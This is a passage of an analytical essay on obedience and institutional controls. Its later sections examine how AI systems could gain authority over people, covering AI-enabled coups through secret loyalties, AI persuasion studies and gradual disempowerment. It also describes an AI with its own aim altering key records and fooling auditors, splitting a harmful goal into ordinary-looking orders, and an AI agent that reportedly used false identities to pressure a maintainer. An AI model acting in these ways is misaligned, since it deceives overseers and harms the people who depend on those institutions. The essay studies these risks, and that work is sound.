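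A second approver adds little if they rely on the first. Suppose a clerk and a finance director must both approve each payment, and each misses 10% of forgeries when checking. If they check independently, both miss a forgery 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But if the director approves 80% of the payments the clerk has passed without looking, a forgery gets through 8.2% of the time (0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1)). These numbers are invented, but two people who each trust the other to be careful could easily skip checks in this way.

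The argument for callbacks and dual approval is based mainly on how the fraud works and on incidents such as the Oregon city's $6 million payment, which its bank recalled after another bank questioned it. Researchers have run large field trials of a different precaution, training employees to recognize fraudulent email.

### What anti-phishing training achieves

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, presented in 2025) analyzes a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. The center sent fake phishing emails to its 19,789 employees in each of eight months in 2023. Anyone who clicked the link failed. Those who failed saw a training page if they were in one of four groups, or only an error message if they were in the fifth.

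On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The center's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. People who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue to retake it.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 31% for a notice about vacation policy. The apparent sender alone does not explain the vacation notice's high rate, because notices about building evacuation and benefits enrollment also seemed to come from the employer, and only about 10% and 8% of recipients clicked on those.

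Employees saw the training only after clicking, so in a typical month about 90% of them saw none. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds. The trial is therefore a better test of training programs as companies usually run them than of what training can do for someone who pays attention. Employees who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may already have been more careful people.

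Lowering the click rate by 1.7 percentage points does little to stop a criminal who can email many employees. If 10% of employees click and the criminal emails 20 of them, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, assuming that employees decide independently. With a click rate of 8.3%, the chance is still about 82%.

Other trials also found little or no benefit from training. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees by Lain and others, in which employees who received training failed more often than those who did not. In a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for failing again.

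Some earlier field studies found that training worked, but they tracked failure rates over time without an untrained group for comparison. If the later emails were easier to recognize, employees would have seemed to improve without learning anything. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) also points out that whether employees click affects whether they get training. Trained and untrained employees may therefore have differed from the start.

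Clicking a link is also different from obeying an order. None of the ten emails in the San Diego trial told anyone to make a payment, so the trial does not measure how often staff would follow a forged instruction from an executive. It still gives companies a good reason to prefer controls that work after an employee has been fooled.

### Permission to object

In a cockpit, the danger is that the captain may be wrong. A callback doesn't help with this, because the first officer already knows who is giving the orders and that the captain is entitled to give them. In the early 1980s, airlines began to introduce crew resource management (CRM), teamwork training meant to make junior crew more willing to speak up and captains more willing to listen.

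Accident investigations show why this seemed necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 37 American accidents from 1978 to 1990 for which it had blamed the flight crew at least in part. In 84% of them, the crew had failed to adequately monitor or challenge one another's errors. The NTSB's *Errors made by captains and first officers in accident flights* (1994) counts 70 of these failures, 54 of them by first officers.

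The count of monitoring failures by first officers does not by itself show excessive deference, because first officers were usually monitoring while the captain flew and so had the most opportunities to fail at it. The count also combines first officers who noticed an error and kept quiet with those who never noticed it.

A 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, which killed 37 people, is a clearer case of an unchallenged order. According to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the wind suddenly changed direction and the captain gave the first officer an incorrect order, which the first officer did not question. GAO judged that pilots had failed to use crew resource management (CRM) correctly in about 15 of the 169 major-airline accidents it examined from 1983 to 1995.

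But silence may not be the main problem. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examined cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents and found that the crew had voiced safety concerns in all but two. Before Kalitta Flight 808 stalled, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed, but the rest of the crew was busy looking for a strobe light. Crews usually responded well to concerns, but in 33 accidents they repeatedly dismissed or ignored them. People also spoke up less in cockpits where others listened poorly.

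The same transcripts don't clearly show whether CRM helped. After about 1981, crews voiced fewer concerns, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that captains had started to listen better, so crews didn't need to repeat warnings. But the statistics printed for this improvement are inconsistent. An F value of 1.685 with 1 and 133 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.2, while the paper reports one below 0.001. This could be a misprint, but until someone corrects it, the improvement is uncertain.

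The transcripts also come only from accidents, so they leave out flights where a first officer persuaded the captain to abandon a bad landing and everyone got home safely. CRM could therefore prevent many crashes without these transcripts showing it. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025) analyzed 412 incidents and found that listening to concerns helped teams regain their grasp of the situation, which made the incidents less severe.

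Hospitals have adopted similar training, such as TeamSTEPPS. Its two-challenge rule asks staff to state a concern at least twice, then take it to someone more senior if the response is still inadequate. The rule is meant for cases like that of Elaine Bromiley, a British patient who died after the team treating her dismissed concerns about her airway. It also helps with the fear of an angry doctor, which Hofling's nurses gave as one reason for obeying. A nurse can tell the doctor that the hospital requires her to ask again.

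An open objection can encourage others to refuse, as it did when peers rebelled in Milgram's laboratory. Someone who cannot safely object in front of a superior may be able to report the order elsewhere. *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) points out that federal law protects US service members' lawful communications with Congress and inspectors general. But a report does not suspend the order, so the harm may be done before anyone investigates.

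### The duty to refuse

A soldier cannot excuse every crime by saying that a superior ordered it. Lieutenant William Calley tried this defense after American soldiers killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in March 1968. He testified that his captain, Ernest Medina, had ordered the killing, but Medina denied this. A court-martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people, and in 1973 the Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction.

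Judge Quinn, writing the court's main opinion in *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* (1973), approved the trial judge's explanation of the law. Any order to kill unresisting people in the soldiers' custody was illegal. A soldier who obeys an illegal order still escapes punishment unless he knew it was illegal or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

In *United States v. Calley*, Calley's lawyers wanted a test based on a person of "the commonest understanding." They argued that a less capable soldier could otherwise face death for disobeying an order in wartime and equally serious punishment for obeying it. Judge Quinn replied that nobody could reasonably have doubted that this order was illegal, since American law had treated the killing of prisoners as murder for a century. Chief Judge Darden dissented, objecting that the court's test was too strict for combat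 and could punish soldiers for a habit of obedience they had learned in training.

The Israeli judge Benjamin Halevy had expressed the same idea after soldiers killed 49 residents of the village of Kafr Qasim in 1956. He wrote in a ruling that the illegality of such an order must wave "like a black flag" above it (quoted in Al-Monitor, 2016).

It is much harder to show that the rule changes what soldiers do. At My Lai, Private James Dursi refused Calley's order to shoot, and Specialist Robert Maples refused to hand over his machine gun. Private Paul Meadlo had the same legal duty but fired alongside Calley. The court's decision came more than five years after the killings.

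### Delay, false alarms and pressure from above

Callbacks are cheap compared with the fraud they might prevent. If a company makes 1,000 large payments a year and each call takes five minutes, the calls take about 83 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost roughly $4,200. They would pay for themselves if they prevented one loss of $123,000, the 2025 average for this fraud, every 29 years.

The delay from checking an instruction seldom matters in an accounts department. eWeek argues that almost no legitimate payment is too urgent to wait a day or two. Pilots caught in a sudden change of wind can't wait that long, and challenging a correct instruction could use up time they need.

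A clerk who calls back to verify every large payment is not accusing her boss of anything, which makes the calls less awkward. But nearly every call will confirm a real order, and after hundreds of confirmations she may stop expecting a forgery and skip the call on a busy afternoon.

Superiors can also make people skip a check on the superiors' own instructions. If a chief executive gets angry whenever the clerk calls to verify an instruction, she will probably call less often, and a forged email telling her not to bother him will look normal. JPMorgan warns that callbacks can fail without a formal, standard procedure. Even with one, callbacks will not help much if the chief executive regularly ignores the procedure.

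In the United States, even a public reminder of the duty to refuse illegal orders has led to a legal fight. In November 2025, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democrats in Congress released a video telling service members that they must refuse such orders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then tried to reduce Kelly's retirement rank and pay. According to Mountain Media News' *Limits on speech rights for military retirees at issue*, the government argued that letting retired officers speak this way could weaken discipline.

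A federal judge blocked the punishment in February 2026. Cole (2026) reported in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly* that two of the three appeals judges seemed inclined to agree with him at a hearing in May. One of them noted that the military academies teach what Kelly had said. But active-duty soldiers have narrower speech rights than a retired officer, and they may reasonably worry about the consequences of repeating it.

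### Harmful orders that follow the rules

The consultant's invoice that the clerk thought was a waste of money would have passed all of these payment controls, because the finance director really sent the instruction and the rules allowed him to. These controls check whether an order follows procedure, so they do little to stop a harmful order that does.

Shulkitas sees the same gap in military doctrine, which requires officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but has no comparable rule for lawful orders that together weaken constitutional government. His examples include emergency powers invoked under real statutes and loyalty tests disguised as routine personnel decisions. Each may look minor to the officer who carries it out. He opposes refusing such orders because officers would then be putting their own judgment above the elected government's. He proposes that they send a written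 objection to their commander, who could still go ahead, and a copy to an inspector general, who may be able to see a pattern across many cases.

The controls are weakest when the person giving the order can also change the procedure. The chief executive who wants to steal $250,000 could raise the limit for dual approval to $500,000 and put one loyal employee in charge of both adding suppliers and entering payments. If that employee called to check the order, the chief executive would confirm it, and no one else would have to approve the payment. To stop him, the company would have to give control of the limits to somebody he cannot overrule or dismiss, such as its board.

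## How an AI system could come to hold authority over people

The chief executive who wanted to steal $250,000 could get around his company's controls because his office let him change them. An AI system holds no office unless people appoint it to one, but they can also let it do the work of someone who holds one. They might sign decisions it has drafted, treat its records as fact, or use it to replace subordinates who could have refused an order.

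AI agents can also hire people through labor platforms. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines this as a way of organizing crimes. The people hired would be working for pay, so they are closer to the driver chasing a bonus than to the clerk who obeys her director.

### Appointment to a post

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot that had helped people use the government's online services since January. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported that Diella would award all public tenders, work that had long attracted bribery and threats. A company that lost a contract would then have had to accept a machine's decision.

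Parliament approved the new cabinet's program with 82 votes in a chamber of 140, while the opposition boycotted the vote, according to Fortune (2025). During the session, the chamber's screens showed a prerecorded video of an avatar in traditional costume. The avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," according to DW.

The opposition asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, the "virtual minister." The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026, largely on procedural grounds. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) reports that the judges nevertheless described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and found that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. They held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power.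 The official to whom the law gives the power keeps it and is responsible for anything he does through the software. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court also wanted human oversight and a way to suspend such a system. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

Diella does not seem to have had much power over tenders in practice either. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that a year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency told investigative journalists that the project was still in development and that her colleagues had only just finished the technical specifications. On November 17, 2026, the government presented a new procurement model. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama announced a second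 AI system, Gjoni, and promised that losing bidders would be able to check the whole process by hand. For now, Diella mainly helps people obtain documents online, and the government counts about 20,000 interactions a day.

Rama gave Diella its title and could presumably take it away, and Diella is publicly known to be software. But a bidder might not know whether a particular result came from the software or from a person who controls it. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. Those tenders did not include Diella's own development, and the investigation is ongoing, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). If an AI system did award contracts, a corrupt official who could alter its results could use it to hide his corruption, because a bidder who would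 have questioned a decision from the official might accept one from the machine.

### Drafts that an official signs

An AI system can hold authority without an official position if the people in charge sign whatever it writes. Suppose a finance director has the system review the day's invoices and draft payment instructions, which he approves in one batch before going home. The clerk then receives an instruction from the right person through the right channel. If she calls him to verify it, he will confirm that he approved it. She is obeying the director, but he may never have thought about that payment.

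Something close to this happened at the American health insurer Cigna, with fairly simple software. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that a program compared treatments with diagnoses and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, rejecting more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was a way to speed up routine payments.

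At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Reading each claim for five minutes would take 25,000 hours. The doctors were legally free to disagree with the software, but a company that has staffed a department for 100 hours of work cannot easily go back to 25,000. An official who hands his judgment to software may therefore keep the legal power to take it back but have little practical ability to do so.

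A company can test how much its officials are deciding. It could mix 20 deliberately faulty payment drafts into the finance director's batch and count how many he stops. If he signs 18 of them, the software is in effect deciding most of the payments, even if the organizational chart gives him that authority. Stopping 18 would suggest that he still makes the decisions and the software only prepares the drafts.

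Often nobody formally grants this kind of authority. It develops as the director finds few mistakes in the drafts and checks them less carefully. The clerk may never learn that software wrote her instructions. Albania may be heading toward this arrangement, since Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes AI that will analyze risk and prepare documentation, not sign contracts. The court's ruling makes the official who signs responsible for the result, which gives him a good reason to read the documents but no extra time to do so.

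### Records that other people treat as fact

Many orders follow automatically from a record. If a branch's accounts show that £5,000 is missing and the manager's contract makes her responsible for losses, she owes £5,000 without anyone having to decide to demand it. Whoever controls the record can therefore trigger the order.

In 1999 the British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon, which sometimes showed shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. The Post Office demanded that the sub-postmasters who ran those branches make up the difference, and many paid from their own savings. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offenses in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in the system had caused false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash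 hundreds of the convictions.

The sub-postmasters and the people who prosecuted them acted on the record for different reasons. Many sub-postmasters knew or strongly suspected that the figures were wrong but paid because they feared losing their branch or going to prison, which is compliance in Kelman's sense. Investigators and lawyers mostly treated the figures as true, and the law encouraged them to, because English courts presume that a computer is working properly unless someone produces evidence that it is not. Sub-postmasters had little access to such evidence.

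Everybody knew that Horizon was a machine, which probably made its figures harder to challenge, since a machine has no motive to steal or lie. The Post Office had given the system its authority and could have withdrawn it at any time. But admitting that one shortfall was false would have cast doubt on earlier convictions, so withdrawing that authority became more embarrassing every year. Sub-postmasters who complained were often told that nobody else had a problem, although colleagues elsewhere were reporting the same thing.

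Horizon was not AI and had no aims, so its errors were not part of a plan. An AI system that kept a company's accounts and had an aim of its own could alter only the records that mattered to that aim, and it could answer an auditor's questions. But a company that knows about Horizon can keep a second set of records that the system cannot change, just as an employee can call the chief executive on a number the email did not supply.

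### Replacing the people who might refuse

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and claim unemployment benefit for the second half. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those for which she had truthfully reported no income. The government would then tell her that she owed money unless she could prove otherwise.

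Before the scheme, compliance officers looked into such discrepancies and could ask an employer for the actual dates of work. They handled about 20,000 cases a year, whereas the automated scheme at its height sent about 20,000 letters a week. An officer who saw that the sum made no sense could have declined to raise the debt, but most letters went out without an officer checking them. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and the following year it announced refunds of A$721 million.

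Ministers and senior officials gave the scheme its authority and kept it running for years despite complaints. People who received the letters often could not tell that no person had looked at their case. The royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful without new legislation. Officials went ahead anyway. There were people in a position to refuse, and this did not prevent the outcome, so it would be wrong to blame automation alone.

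Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the same reasoning to governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the Soviet coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to agree or obey.

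Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could deploy AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then install throughout the government and the army. A few people at one AI company or in one government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. The safeguards they propose include AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and rules that spread access among several institutions.

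In these scenarios a human usually ends up in charge, with AI systems as subordinates. The systems matter because they remove other people's chance to refuse. They would hold authority over the public only in the limited way a police officer does, by carrying out someone else's orders.

One objection is that human subordinates are a weaker safeguard than the argument assumes. At Józefów, the commander invited his men to refuse, and nearly all of them stayed. An AI system that reliably refused unlawful orders could improve on Battalion 101, though that depends on who sets the rules it follows. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would probably agree, since they want developers to build such systems. A second objection is that the scenario needs AI systems that can do nearly everything an army and a civil service do, including physical work, while opponents of the coup have no comparable systems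 of their own. That makes a sudden coup by one person less likely, but a leader would only need to replace the people whose refusal could stop him.

### How persuasive AI systems are

People who are reassured by the idea of a persuasion ceiling assume that AI systems cannot be much more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and people across 18,978 typed conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June and since revised.

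In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and no individual human did better than the AI average.

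The advantage extended to donating money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system increased donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

If there is a ceiling on persuasion, the best human persuaders had not reached it, at least in typed conversation. Other results in the same paper fit the idea of a ceiling better. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the number of claims they could make. Accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well.

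More claims also bring diminishing returns. The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and were 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted version, which made about 12. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling should add about the same amount, here 4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12), or about 2.6 points. Gaining another 10 points would take almost four more doublings, or more than 500 claims in a conversation. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but people would not read that many claims in a quarter of an hour.

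The AI systems' effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An AI system that relied on persuasion might therefore have to keep persuading the same people, whereas the clerk pays her director's invoices every month without being given reasons for any of them.

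### Does a system with authority need to persuade anyone?

Critics of the ceiling argument say that it addresses the wrong risk. A system that can issue valid instructions doesn't need exceptional persuasive power, because people can follow the instructions without agreeing with them. Experiments with AI supervisors suggest that people do follow a machine's instructions, though somewhat less readily than a person's, and warehouse workers already spend whole shifts following instructions from a scanner.

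Defenders of the argument reply that someone must first be convinced to grant the authority, so the ceiling still applies at that point. This is true in a sense, but other people or the person's own interests can do the convincing. Diella did not persuade Rama to make it a minister. The Post Office adopted its system to replace paper accounts, and Australian ministers adopted theirs to save money. An AI system may only need to be cheap and reasonably good at the job to be given authority.

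When an AI system does have to persuade people, it may need to persuade very few. One executive can require 5,000 employees to follow its instructions without asking them. An executive is harder to persuade than a survey participant, because he has advisers, rivals and something to lose. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of a single conversation, while a system that worked with him every day could talk to him hundreds of times and earn his trust by giving accurate advice.

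An AI system that has not been given authority can fail when it pressures people. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. This is a single case involving an agent with no institutional standing, so it is weak evidence of how often such pressure would work.

The defenders' second reply is that granted authority is narrow and revocable. Albania is a good example. Diella got a grand title, but a year later a court ruled that it had no public powers. Amazon likewise changed its idle-time warning with a decision at headquarters. But Horizon's authority was revocable too, and the people who could have revoked it defended it for about 20 years. Authority is revoked only if somebody notices the problem, has the power to act, and is willing to bear the cost and embarrassment. Narrow authority is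 also less reassuring when the task is approving payments or deciding who owes the government money.

Their third reply is that people refuse flagrant orders. Some evidence supports this. Few students in Palermo would give false testimony for a professor, and the cook in the Kentucky restaurant walked out. Yet most of the men at Józefów carried out an order that was as flagrant as an order can be. An AI system with a harmful aim would also have little reason to give flagrant orders if it could divide the work into payments, file changes and deliveries that each look ordinary. The accounts clerk would see only one invoice, and a request to pay it would fall well inside her zone of indifference.

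The ceiling argument is therefore less reassuring than its defenders hope. It gives some reason to doubt that an AI system could talk a determined opponent into handing over power, but very little reason to think that the system would be harmless once people had handed over power for reasons of their own. The defenders' point about revocation is much stronger, but it depends on whether somebody outside the system can still check it and switch it off, which has nothing to do with persuasion.

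### Authority that nobody decided to grant

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over economies and governments without a coup or any AI system plotting against them. Companies serve people's interests partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. All of these people can withhold their cooperation. As AI systems take over their work, institutions will have less reason to take people's wishes into account.

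An AI system could gain authority over people through steps that can each be sensible. A company that lets software approve its payments saves money, and a competitor that refuses may lose business. A ministry that automates its casework clears its backlog. The steps also reinforce one another, because companies that depend on AI can lobby for laws that favor it, and a government that collects most of its taxes from automated companies has less need to please workers. No one has to be convinced that AI should be in charge. By the time people object, they may be unable to run the institutions without it, and may no longer have the economic or political power to insist on a change.

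The most serious challenge to the claim that people can revoke authority they have granted is that they may come to depend on the system that holds it. Horizon became hard to withdraw after one organization had relied on it for some years. Kulveit and colleagues imagine the same happening across a whole society, where auditors, courts and the press may depend on similar systems.

One weakness in this argument is that people keep some influence even when institutions stop needing their labor. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, and politicians in many democracies treat them with great care. Norway's government receives enormous oil revenues and still answers to its citizens, though the governments of several other oil states do not. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the order matters. A country that settles who controls its AI systems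 before it depends on them may do much better than one that tries afterward.

AI systems could also give people more power over institutions. A capable assistant might have helped a sub-postmaster find others with false shortfalls within a week, and could have explained the averaging error to a welfare recipient in a minute. Whether that happens depends partly on what developers build. Sunehag (2026) argues in *From Grind to Grasp* that developers should train agents to leave authority over social arrangements with their users, even when other agents try to redirect them.

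Kulveit and colleagues must also assume that people will not respond effectively as their influence shrinks. So far, people have sometimes responded effectively. Albanian deputies went to court within about a year of Diella's appointment, and California and the European Union have passed laws that require a person to take part when software would cause someone to lose their job. These responses came while workers, voters and judges still had plenty of influence, so they are encouraging about the early stages but much weaker evidence about the later ones.
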